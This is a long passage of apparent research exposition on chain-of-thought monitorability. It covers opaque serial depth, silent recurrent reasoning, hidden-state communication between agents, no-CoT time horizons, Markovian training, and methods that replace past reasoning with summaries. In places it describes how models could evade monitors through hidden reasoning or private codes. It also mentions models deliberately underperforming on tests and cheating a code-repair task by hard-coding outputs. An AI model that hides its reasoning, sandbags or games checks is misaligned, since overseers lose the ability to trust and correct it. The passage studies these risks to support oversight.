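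The 17,000 figure is a rough guide, since the measure sometimes counts steps that could not support reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, gets 12,200 steps of depth from a repeated normalization that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Redwood considers counting such steps a flaw in its definition.

The depth of the largest commercial models is not public. The closest thing to a disclosure is Pachocki's statement that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4, and Redwood thinks OpenAI's models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. But if the statement is accurate, Astra is still far shallower than a model that makes 50 silent passes between reports.

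Outsiders can't check a statement like this. Redwood Research, in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), asks companies to publish the depths of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and to have third parties verify the figures. A company could give each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth without revealing its design.

### Many models at once

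Opaque serial depth doesn't measure how much work happens in parallel. If 100 copies of a silent model work on a project at the same time, each for 1,000 passes, no chain of dependent operations has to be longer than 1,000 passes, whether the copies exchange text or hidden vectors. But if they exchange vectors, nobody can read what they send each other, and the 100 copies amount to one very large hidden computation.

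To capture this difference, Redwood Research proposes a second quantity, the total number of arithmetic operations in the largest opaque system. An opaque system is one or more models whose interaction doesn't go through readable text. If the 100 copies exchange only text, each is a separate system, but if they exchange vectors, they form one system with 100 times as much computation.

The total amount of hidden computation cannot replace depth as a measure, because it barely distinguishes a single recurrent model from a conventional one. In a conventional model, every new token already draws on cached states from the whole context. Producing those states takes a lot of hidden computation in total, even though no path through it is long.

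The total does show that text between models is worth keeping even if each model reasons silently. Redwood Research would prefer that developers avoid deep recurrence altogether, but if they adopt it anyway, Redwood recommends that they at least not build groups of agents that communicate in hidden states. One concern is that connecting deeply recurrent models through their hidden states may be easy once the models work, even if getting them to work takes a lot of research. Redwood also notes that agents that share parts of their caches could communicate in ways that are hard to monitor while adding little to the depth.

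A design based on reports has to apply the same rule to messages from other agents. Clearing a model's hidden state achieves little if the next segment can get a copy from another agent.

### What models can do without writing

A model's depth limits how long a silent chain of reasoning can be, but the model may not use that depth well. To find out what models can do silently, testers give them problems to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

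In December the UK AI Security Institute reported further results from its mathematics tests. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). No model the institute had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. The institute's September figure for Astra was 30.9 minutes, so the exact length is uncertain, but Astra is far ahead of its predecessors in both sets of results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December figures, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

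The result extends beyond mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, describes a test of Astra on a broader set of tasks that the same researchers had built for an earlier study. They estimate that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task. Earlier that year, they had forecast that half-hour horizons were several years away. Astra's advantage was clearest on tasks that require many dependent steps, such as puzzles and lookups in which each result determines where to look next. Extra depth should help most on these tasks, although better use of the same depth would also explain the advantage.

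In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes of such gains. It reports that models do better without written reasoning if their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better, and that some architectural changes also help. Pachocki, one of the paper's authors, had in September attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability to causes other than its architecture. The two positions are compatible because the finding doesn't reveal which changes Astra contains, but it does confirm that architecture can have this effect. In December, draganover (2026) gathered more evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and called on all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

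Perplexity matters for the design of reports because it can improve while depth stays the same. Companies routinely lower it, since they train base models to minimize something close to it. Next year's model will therefore probably fit more reasoning into a segment of 50 passes than this year's, even if both have the same number of layers.

Tests without written reasoning also have weaknesses. Redwood Research points out that a model made to answer immediately may not try hard or may deliberately underperform, and that fine-tuning it to answer immediately could teach it new abilities. Testers also have to wait until the model exists, whereas developers can calculate its depth from the design. Redwood therefore recommends tracking both depth and test results.

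### Difficulty is relative to the model

If a model can solve a problem without writing out steps, any steps it writes should have little influence on its answer. Jia and Mu's experiment fits this, since Gemma-2-9B followed inserted errors far more often on hard datasets than on easy ones. But the datasets also differed in format and in the kind of error inserted, so Jia and Mu checked whether difficulty was the cause.

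Their cleanest evidence comes from within one general-knowledge test, where every question has four options and the inserted errors are of the same kinds. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in the "global facts" category. Across 28,584 continuations from all the datasets, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. Making a numerical error larger or smaller also had little effect, changing the share of followed errors by at most 4 percentage points.

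Difficulty here is relative to the model. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions correctly than Gemma on all three main datasets. It also followed more of the errors on all three, following 12.4% on grade-school mathematics, 62.8% on general knowledge and 65.5% on the hardest set. All the models studied were small (at most about 9 billion parameters). The model with special training in reasoning fitted the pattern poorly.

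If the pattern holds for larger models, written steps lose influence as a model improves, because hard tasks become easy for it. More silent passes between reports should have the same effect. In these experiments the question stayed in view, so a capable model could ignore what it had written. A reader that sees only the report can't do that. But the writer still selects what to report after finishing its silent work, and the more of the task it can finish in one segment, the less information later steps need from the report.

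### How often a model should report

No one has measured these effects in a large model built around reports, so developers can only infer the right spacing. A developer who wanted to stay below the depth of today's deepest open models could allow the example model only three silent passes between reports. That leaves little room for silent reasoning, and a model that writes a token after every pass is doing ordinary chain of thought. With 50 passes, the developer would accept about 14 times the depth of the deepest open chain-of-thought model in exchange for longer silent work. The model would be much easier to oversee than one that reasons silently without interruption, but harder to oversee than one that writes out its reasoning.

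A fixed number of passes is also unlikely to suit every model, since some get much more done in a pass than others. A better method would be to let the model work for a given number of passes without a report, test it on the kinds of task that cause concern, and shorten the segment until it rarely succeeds. The published horizons are the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, and a model with a 40-minute horizon will sometimes finish a task that takes a person two hours. To rule out a harmful plan that fits into one segment, the developer therefore needs to know the task length at which success becomes rare, which is well beyond the horizon.

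These tests would have to be repeated for each new model, and possibly for each kind of task. Geiping and colleagues' looped model soon stopped improving on commonsense questions as it ran more loops, but it kept improving on mathematics. A segment of 50 passes might therefore add very little on some tasks and a great deal on others, and its depth alone would not be enough to tell which.

Frequent reports also can't expose an influence that takes almost no computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The models needed written reasoning to solve a difficult medical diagnosis task. The patient's sex strongly affected their diagnoses, but their reasoning almost never mentioned it. More frequent reports would probably not have helped, because such a bias can take effect within a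 single forward pass.

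## Answering from the report alone

A reader that can see the original problem may solve it again and ignore the report. The simplest remedy is to hide the problem from the reader, and a few researchers have trained language models in nearly this way. Their models reason in writing, not silently, so the results apply to only part of the proposed design. The closest match is Markovian training, in which a model reads a question, writes out its reasoning, and must then answer without seeing the question again. Two older methods each offered a partial solution.

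### Programs and separate readers

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model turn each question into a program, which an ordinary interpreter ran. In one question, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that. The model's program converted 2 hours to 120 minutes, doubled the result and added 40, and the interpreter returned 280. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model got the units wrong and answered 120.

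An interpreter is in some ways an ideal reader. It never receives the question, it can solve the problem only in the way the program specifies, and it runs each line of code as a programmer would expect. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the method reached 72.3% accuracy with Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, compared with 63.3% for ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy fell by about 51 points when Codex had to work out the program's result itself. But on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that rely on general knowledge, the method reached only 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary chain of thought. Codex made many syntax errors in the logic language it had to use there. Such questions are also often hard because they require recalling facts, which an interpreter can't help with.

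Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that how the model gets from question to program remains opaque. For instance, the model correctly answered a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great, but it listed Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan in its reasoning. The programs also contain English comments, which the interpreter skips, so a person who reads only the comments does not see the code that runs.

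In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) kept the reasoning in English. They had found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given reasoning that supported a different one. Their method, FRODO, uses one small model to write the reasoning and another to answer. The second model is trained on pairs of examples that share a question. In one example, correct reasoning leads to the correct answer. In the other, altered reasoning leads to a wrong answer, which the model must give, so it can't tell from the question alone which answer to choose. On StrategyQA, swapping in altered reasoning lowered accuracy by 39.9 points after this training, compared with 32.2 points after standard training.

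However, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASE* that FRODO's second model can still read the question. They tested FRODO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by replacing the reasoning with dots and measuring the share of answers that changed. FRODO raised this share from 13.6% to 48.0% in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 47.0% to 7.4% in Qwen3-8B. Training a model to use the reasoning evidently doesn't ensure that it will, as long as it can still read the question.

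### Training with the question removed

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, take away the alternative. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its current state, and here the state is a short text. The method has two functions:

- The state-update function u_θ(c | q) is the probability that the model writes the text c after it sees the question q.
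- The prediction function π_θ(a | c) is the probability that the model gives the answer a after it sees only c.

Both functions use the same language model, with weights θ, first as writer and then as reader. The writer also gets a fixed instruction that states its token limit.

The training reward is high if the reader can easily predict the correct answer from the text:

R = ln π_θ(a | c) − ln π′(a | c′)

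The prime marks a frozen copy of the model from before training, and c′ is the text that this copy writes for the same question. In one GSM8K question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, 10 times as much as the smallest, and the model has to find the difference between their weights. The frozen copy set up the equation 10x = 120 and stopped. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted the result from 120, and wrote that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. Suppose the reader gives 108 a probability of 80% after reading the trained model's text, and the frozen copy gives it 5% after reading its own. The reward is then ln 0.8 − ln 0.05 = ln 16, or about 2.8.

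Training changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇ln u_θ(c | q) + ∇ln π_θ(a | c)]

The first term is the policy gradient, which makes the writer more likely to produce texts that earned a high reward. The second term directly trains the reader to get the answer out of a given text. Most reinforcement learning has only the first term, because the reward comes from outside the model. The second appears here because the model being trained also computes the reward. In practice, the software samples a batch of texts, subtracts the batch's mean reward from each text's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each text is scored relative to the others in its batch.

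A penalty limits how far the writer's language can drift from that of the frozen copy. It equals 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln u_θ(c | q) − ln u′(c | q) over the texts the writer produces. A text that the frozen copy would almost never write adds a large penalty, which discourages private codes but doesn't rule them out.

The last constraint is a length cap of 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task. This is far more than an answer needs, since choosing among four options takes two bits and 50 tokens can carry more than 800. The cap can also leave room for a copy of the question. The frog question, at 33 words, would fit easily into the 100 tokens allowed for GSM8K texts. A reader that received such a copy could try to solve the problem again, but it has to answer at once, without writing any steps, so it can re-derive only what the model can work out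 silently in a few forward passes.

The reward depends only on the answer, so a text that read only "The answer is 108" would earn a high reward. The writer includes steps either because they help it find the answer or because the original model wrote that way and the penalty preserves this behavior. Wang and colleagues chose not to train their own system on text alone, partly because they expected that this might produce poor reasoning that simply reveals the answer.

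### Accuracy with and without the question

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, Viteri and colleagues also trained a second model with the same settings, except that its reader received the question as well as the text.

| Task | Token cap | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
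| MMLU (general knowledge) | 150 | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 50 | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 150 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Mean | | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

On ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and the sums, the differences between the twins are well within the margins of error. Hiding the question clearly lowered accuracy on GSM8K (by 6.2 points) and MMLU (by 13.2 points), but both gaps also depend on the details of training. A variant with unnormalized rewards reached 62.8% on MMLU with the question hidden, which would more than halve the gap. Leaving out the direct gradient raised accuracy on GSM8K to 62.2%, close to the twin's, but lowered it on the sums to 81.0%. The mean loss of 3.6 points is therefore a rough figure for one training recipe.

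The improvement over the original model looks more impressive than it is. On MMLU the original model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably had trouble with the unusual format as well as the questions. When Wang and colleagues gave an untuned Llama-3.1-8B the ARC-Challenge questions in the normal way, with a few worked examples, it answered 86.2% correctly, more than either of the trained twins. On ARC-Challenge, at least, Markovian training seems to have taught the model to work through a short text when answering questions it could already answer.

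How well the method works also depends on the model and the task. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K with the question hidden, and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge. But on the sums, where Llama got almost everything right, Qwen improved only from 0.0% to 0.5%.

Another experiment used a task with no single right answer. The model saw 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote up to 50, and then had to predict the article's next 100 using only what it had written. Given the opening of the article on apoptosis, a form of cell death, the untrained model commented on the passage's formal style, while the trained model condensed the passage. The excerpt ended in the middle of a word, at "an", and so did the condensed version. The fragment helps the model predict the continuation, "d death", but a person writing a summary for someone else would surely have left it out.

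With the article hidden, the model had an average log-probability of −2.56 on this task, better than the twin's −2.90. The twin had the same information plus the article, so it could have matched that score by ignoring the article. Its lower score must come from how the training went, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between the two.

### Corrupting the text

To test how much each reader relied on the text, Viteri and colleagues damaged it by deleting tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, or cutting off the beginning or the end. They damaged between 20% and 100% of the text and compared how much accuracy each reader lost. On average, the reader without the question lost 25.0 points more than its twin on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On the sums, it lost 1.5 points less. On Wikipedia, its extra loss in log-probability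 grew from 0.24 with 20% damage to 0.98 with 100%.

Most of this follows from the setup. Once the software has deleted the whole text, the reader without the question has nothing to answer from, while the twin can still see the question and try to answer it. The twins also differ both in their training and in what they can see during the test, so we can't tell from the results how the twin would have reacted to damaged text if the software had hidden the question from it too.

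Wang and colleagues' method, CASE, trains a model on altered reasoning and on misleading or empty questions, and stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question when the model answers. In Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, replacing the reasoning with dots changed 13.6% of answers without the method, 14.0% with only the training, and 56.0% with only the block on attention. So on this task, limiting what the model could see made its answers depend on the reasoning far more than the training did.

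CASE doesn't fully isolate the text, though. On multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay in view. The answer can also attend to hidden states that the model computed for the reasoning while it could see the question, so information can still bypass the text through the reasoning's cache entries. Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question and letting the model answer from the words alone, as Markovian training does. Accuracy and dependence on the reasoning were both worse than with the block on attention, so their model may have been using something in those hidden states.

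The sums are the most informative case because the twins were almost equally sensitive on them. An 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to add 15 numbers without writing out the steps, so seeing the question doesn't help the twin when the text is wrong. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the correct numbers in the question may even have confused it by contradicting the damaged calculation. But the difference was only 1.5 points, which may just mean that both readers depended on the text about equally. The gap was largest on ARC-Challenge, where the twin could often answer from the question alone. As in He and colleagues' experiments, a reader that couldn't redo the work depended on the text even when it could see the question.

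It is less clear which part of the text the readers used. For the sums, the writer listed a running total after each number and then stated the result. Replacing 20% of the characters made about half of the correct answers wrong, which is the loss to expect if the reader only copied the final result. Nearly all these sums have three digits, and the chance that a 20% replacement rate hits at least one of three digits is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Viteri and colleagues instead take the loss as a sign that every digit in the chain affects the answer. But the published example contains more than 100 digits, so almost no answers would have survived if the reader had needed all of them. The writer presumably needed the running totals to reach the result, but the reader may not have used them.

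The ARC-Challenge results raise a similar question, because the writer's stated reasons may have played no part in its choice. Cutting off the beginning of the text lowered accuracy by 43.9 points more for the reader without the question than for its twin with the question, while cutting off the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. This would happen if the writer tended to state its choice first and add reasons afterwards. Checking this would require reading a sample of the texts, since the published accuracies can't confirm it.

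### Giving the text to other models

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the writer and reader had developed a private code, which other models should have trouble reading. They gave the texts that Llama wrote for GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, and measured how much probability each assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose for all three during training, along with Llama's own reward. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far smaller and weaker than Llama, so it should not be able to decode anything sophisticated. Viteri and colleagues therefore conclude that the texts contain reasoning in natural language.

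The fact that GPT-2 benefits at all is good evidence that the answer isn't in a code only Llama understands, but much weaker evidence about the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) points out that a text may help another model just because it contains the answer. The frog text ends with the statement that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more, so GPT-2 only needs to repeat the number. GPT-2 would benefit just as much if the earlier steps were wrong or irrelevant. Paul and colleagues had seen the same thing in their training data, where explanations for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer and ordinary training taught models to copy it.

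With Wikipedia text, there is no such answer to copy. Averaged over six runs, Llama's predictions from texts that Mistral wrote also improved as Mistral trained. This is better evidence that the content is readable, but it concerns how well a model condenses a passage rather than how well it reports a line of reasoning.

A better test of the reasoning is to cut the text off before it reaches a conclusion. *Reasoning that Travels* gives other models partial texts under two conditions. In one, the receiving model has to answer immediately, which shows what it can extract from the text. In the other, it may reason further first, so a partial text can also help by giving it a good start. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) applies the same idea to training by giving a model extra reward if a different, frozen model can continue from the first model's truncated reasoning and reach the correct answer.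 Unlike the Markovian reward, this encourages intermediate steps that are useful to other models. However, the frozen model can do much of the reasoning itself, so its success partly reflects its own ability.

### Relying on a text that misleads

If a model predicts much better with its chain of thought than without it, and has no other access to the question, it must have used the chain of thought. *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, an earlier version of the Markovian work, argued more broadly that if a model can predict future text, it must have used its chain of thought to understand the context. This is too strong, because a model can predict a good deal without the chain of thought. It can guess the right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question a quarter of the time, and it can predict some of a Wikipedia article from how such articles usually continue.

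The report may still be unfaithful even if the reader relies on it completely. In the supplier example, a note saying the manager likes supplier B might sway the writer, but the writer could still report only "B is cheapest".

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls a chain of thought complete if the prompt adds no information about the answer once the chain is known. This is written I(P;A | C) = 0, where P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer. The paper introduces this condition to catch hidden influences such as the manager's note. It can do so in an ordinary model, because the note may affect the answer directly. But if the reader never sees the prompt, the condition holds automatically, whatever the writer leaves out. The note now affects the writer's choice of words, which the condition doesn't cover.

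Their experiments also suggest that a model can be more open about what influenced its answer yet depend less on its chain of thought. They added hints to difficult science questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, but hiding the chain of thought shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less. This compares only two models, and a second measure of dependence, based on gradients, ranked them the other way. Jia and colleagues consider the measure based on hiding the chain of thought unreliable for judging faithfulness, which is a reason for caution with perturbation results in general.

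On the other hand, making a model depend on its text may lead it to reveal more in that text. Jia and colleagues tried several ways to weaken the prompt's direct influence on the answer during training, while keeping the prompt visible whenever the model was generating text. In one task, arithmetic prompts included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. In another, the model had to repair faulty code but could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs. With these methods, the models' written reasoning revealed more of their use of the guess and their cheating. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and nobody has shown the same effect for reports of hidden reasoning.

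Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation. They accept that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it, but they consider this unlikely because of the length cap and the penalty on unusual language. Neither seems to make this much harder. Models often write plausible justifications after the fact without any special training, so the frozen copy would be likely to produce similar text and the penalty would be small, and 50 tokens are enough for a short justification. The difficulty of the task is a better safeguard, because a model that can't add 15 numbers silently has to write down running totals to get the sum right.

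### Written work and silent work

This safeguard would be much weaker in a model that reasons silently. In Markovian training, the writer includes steps such as "48 + 35 = 83" because the text is its working memory as well as its message to the reader. A model with 50 silent passes before each report might add the numbers first and then write only "761". The Markovian reward would rate that report highly, so the training could lead the model to report results without the steps behind them.

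A developer who wanted more than the result would need another way to get it, such as interrupting the silent work partway through, so that the reader needs the running total and the remaining numbers to continue. The reward would then favor a report of the intermediate state, but still not of how the writer reached it. Viteri and colleagues did not test this. Their models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each problem involved a single handover from writer to reader, so no error or omission could pass through several reports in a row.

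## Replacing past reasoning with a summary

A model that works through a long problem in pieces has to hand over its results many times, rather than once, as in Markovian training. Several research groups have built systems in which the software cuts the reasoning trace after a few thousand tokens, keeps a short text (the state), and has the model continue from that text.

These systems discard past reasoning to save computation. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so a trace that is twice as long needs about four times as much attention computation. If the model starts afresh every few thousand tokens, the computation grows only in proportion to the length. But the model loses whatever it doesn't carry forward, so these systems test whether a report can serve as memory. They all reason in writing, so a person could have read the discarded reasoning.

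### Summaries the model writes for itself

In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to work in rounds:

1. The model reads the question, reasons for up to about 4,000 tokens and writes a summary of its progress.
2. The software starts a new prompt that contains only the question and the summary.
3. The model reasons further and writes a new summary, which replaces the old one.
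4. The rounds continue until the model writes a conclusion instead of a summary, or until it has used ten rounds.

InftyThink is close to the proposed design in that the same model writes and reads the summaries, and in each round it sees only the summaries and the question.

The models learned to do this by imitation. Yan and colleagues took 220,000 solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had written without interruption. They cut the solutions at sentence or paragraph breaks and had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, write a summary at each cut. This gave them 333,000 training examples. One weakness is that DeepSeek-R1 had all its earlier reasoning in view when it wrote each piece, so a piece may use a result that the summary omits. The model also learns to imitate Llama's summaries without any feedback on whether they help in the next round.

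Even so, the method mostly improved accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.0% on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 32.9% for the same model trained on the uncut solutions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 53.0%, compared with 43.9%. The gains were smaller for larger models, and the two largest models did slightly worse with summaries on MATH-500.

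Without this training, summaries mostly lowered accuracy. Yan and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on uncut solutions, interrupted it every 4,000 tokens, and had it continue from a summary. They tried three summarizers on three benchmarks, and accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations. The largest drop, from 34.7% to 26.8%, came when the model summarized its own reasoning on the science questions.

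*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback on whether the summaries lead to a correct answer. After first learning by imitation, the model attempts each problem several times. Every round in an attempt gets the same reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A first summary that leaves out something essential therefore tends to get a lower reward, even though the failure shows up only several rounds later. In one version, the reward for a correct answer is also multiplied by 1 − ((n − 1)/5)², where n is the number of rounds, so a correct answer gets 0.84 after three rounds and 0.36 after five.

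Trained with only the reward for correctness, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 29.5% to 50.9% on AIME 2024. The same kind of training on uninterrupted reasoning raised its score to only 38.8%.

Yan and colleagues then replaced the model's summaries with ones from an outside model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 2.9 points before reinforcement learning but lowered it by 2.5 points afterwards. The same reversal occurred on two other sets of competition problems, so the training made the model's own summaries more useful to it than the larger model's.

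This could mean that the summaries had become more complete, or that the model had developed conventions that only it understood. Yan and colleagues also gave the summaries to the model they had started from. It continued less well than the trained model, but it was also a weaker solver, so this test doesn't show which explanation is right. With an outsider's summaries, the trained model lost little and still scored 48.4%, so most of its 21-point improvement can't depend on conventions that only it understood.

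For future work, Yan and colleagues suggest replacing the text of the summaries with latent tokens or learned memory slots, which might preserve more of the reasoning. That would also remove the text bottleneck.

### Keeping the last tokens

Delethink, the method that Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Markovian Thinker*, replaces past reasoning with excerpts copied word for word rather than a separate summary. The model first reasons for 8,000 tokens. The software then builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model adds up to 4,000 new tokens before the software builds the next prompt. With four such continuations, it can reason for 24,000 tokens in total.

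At each cut, the software clears the cache and recomputes the activations of the copied tokens from their text, so no information from the deleted reasoning passes through the cache.

The training reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Only the end of each chunk is kept, so restating important results there can help the model answer correctly, and Aghajohari and colleagues say that it learns to do so. Still, the state is an excerpt of the reasoning itself, long enough to hold as many bits as a whole hidden vector.

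A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat one trained to reason for 24,000 tokens without interruption. It also kept improving when given more tokens than in training, and needed as many as 140,000 to solve some AIME 2025 problems. It did slightly worse with a 2,000-token tail and clearly worse with a 1,000-token tail, though even then training brought it above the original model.

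Models with no such training also performed well. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, nearly matched its usual scores on competition mathematics and science questions when the software cut its reasoning into 16,000-token chunks. Solving these problems apparently requires little of the reasoning before the most recent part. Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a harder test because the words a model has already found can drop out of the tail. Models without the training remained competitive on crosswords but showed clear limits.

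### A reward for preserving predictions

A reward for the final answer gives little information about any particular summary, because the model may make a careless mistake after a good summary or recover by luck from a bad one. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) score each summary directly.

The system has two models, a solver that does the reasoning and never changes, and a summarizer. When the solver's window reaches 4,096 tokens, the software cuts the trace. The summarizer then reads the question and everything in the window except the last 128 tokens, and writes a summary of at most 512 tokens. The solver continues from the question, the summaries and the last 128 tokens word for word. The summarizer is instructed to imitate the solver's voice, including words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and the software inserts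 the summary into the solver's turn, so the solver reads it as its own earlier thinking.

The reward, called Delta-KL, rests on the idea that a good summary should leave the solver's next words as they would have been with the full reasoning in view. Before training, the solver reasons for 4,096 tokens on each question and then writes eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. To score a state s, which consists of a summary and the last 128 tokens, the software calculates for each token y of a continuation

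Δ(s) = ln p(y | s) − ln p(y | full reasoning).

The solver computes both probabilities, and in both cases it also sees the question and the earlier part of the continuation. Δ is zero if the solver gives the token the same probability from the state as from its full reasoning, and negative if the probability from the state is lower. The average of −Δ over many tokens estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions.

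Used alone, this average strongly favors copying. The next words usually depend most on the last few, so a copy of the last tokens predicts them well even if it omits a result that the solver will soon need. Cao and Xie therefore also calculate Δ for a copy of the last 640 tokens, which is as long as a full summary plus the tail. Each token then gets a weight equal to what the copy loses on it:

w = max(0, −Δ(copy))

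R(s) = Σ w · min(Δ(s), 0) / Σ w

The software averages R over the continuations. A token has no weight if the copy predicts it as well as the full reasoning does. The minimum prevents unusually good predictions of some tokens from offsetting bad predictions of others. A summary that reaches the length limit loses a further point.

Here is an example with invented probabilities for a continuation of 22 tokens:

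| Tokens | Full reasoning | Copy of the last tokens | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 routine words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A number from an early result | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The name of the next step | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The plain average of Δ is −0.13 for the copy and −0.40 for the summary, so the copy would score higher because of the 20 routine words. With the weights, those words no longer count, and the summary scores higher, at −0.52 compared with −1.73 for the copy.

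This reward needs no correct answers and no stronger model as a teacher. It also favors summaries that accurately describe the solver's position. If the solver has made a mistake that it is about to build on, a summary that corrects the mistake without mentioning it will usually score worse than one that repeats it.

However, the continuations extend only 1,024 tokens past the cut, so a summary can drop anything needed only after that point without a penalty. The reward also depends on the solver's predictions, not on whether a person could understand the summary. An odd phrase that happened to improve those predictions would score as well as a clear explanation, though the summaries that Cao and Xie published read as ordinary mathematical prose.

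### Sixty-four multiplications

Cao and Xie first tried the method on a task where they could follow the solver's progress closely. One prompt contained 64 unrelated multiplications, such as 667 × 34, and a 1.5-billion-parameter solver had to answer them in order. The software cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens, keeping only the question and a state of at most 256 tokens. As a rough upper limit, they used a statement, written by rule, of which problems were finished.

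| What the solver kept after each cut | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| First 100 tokens and last 156, as in Delethink | 70.7% |
| Summary by an untrained summarizer and last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| Summary by a trained summarizer and last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| Rule-written statement of progress and last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Copying the last 256 tokens, with no summary, raised the score by 27.1 points, while the trained summarizer raised it by 35.3. About three quarters of the summarizer's improvement therefore came from shortening the context. When the context was not shortened, the solver got fewer than 5% of the last problems right, even though they were unrelated to the earlier ones. Its old calculations were evidently interfering with its work.

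The remaining 8.2 points depend on what the trained summaries contain. One run also shows the effect of an omission. The cut fell in the middle of Problem 13, and the untrained summary gave only the current multiplication, so the solver completed it, presented the result as its final answer and stopped. It never attempted the other 51 problems, although they were still in the prompt. The trained summary from the same point also stated that Problems 1 to 12 were done. With that summary, the solver moved on to Problem 14 and eventually got 63 of the 64 problems right.

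Of the untrained summaries, 52% stated which problems were done, compared with 90% of the trained ones. The share of runs in which the solver mistook its current problem for the whole task fell from 8.6% to 1.0%.

The task is an easy test of memory, though. The question lists all 64 problems, none depends on an earlier answer, and the answers already given count whether or not the solver remembers them. The solver only has to know its place in the list, which takes six bits.

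### Mathematics and puzzles

Harder problems require the solver to carry results forward. Cao and Xie used 220 competition mathematics problems and three kinds of puzzle. In zebra puzzles, the player works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goals. Futoshiki is a number grid with inequality signs between some cells. The solver could write up to 32,000 tokens per problem. The puzzle results are for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

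| Task | No cuts | Delethink | Untrained summarizer | Trained summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B solver | 16.1% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| Mathematics, 4B solver | 40.4% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Zebra | 48.1% | 52.2% | 51.5% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban | 37.5% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Futoshiki | 45.2% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 46.1% |

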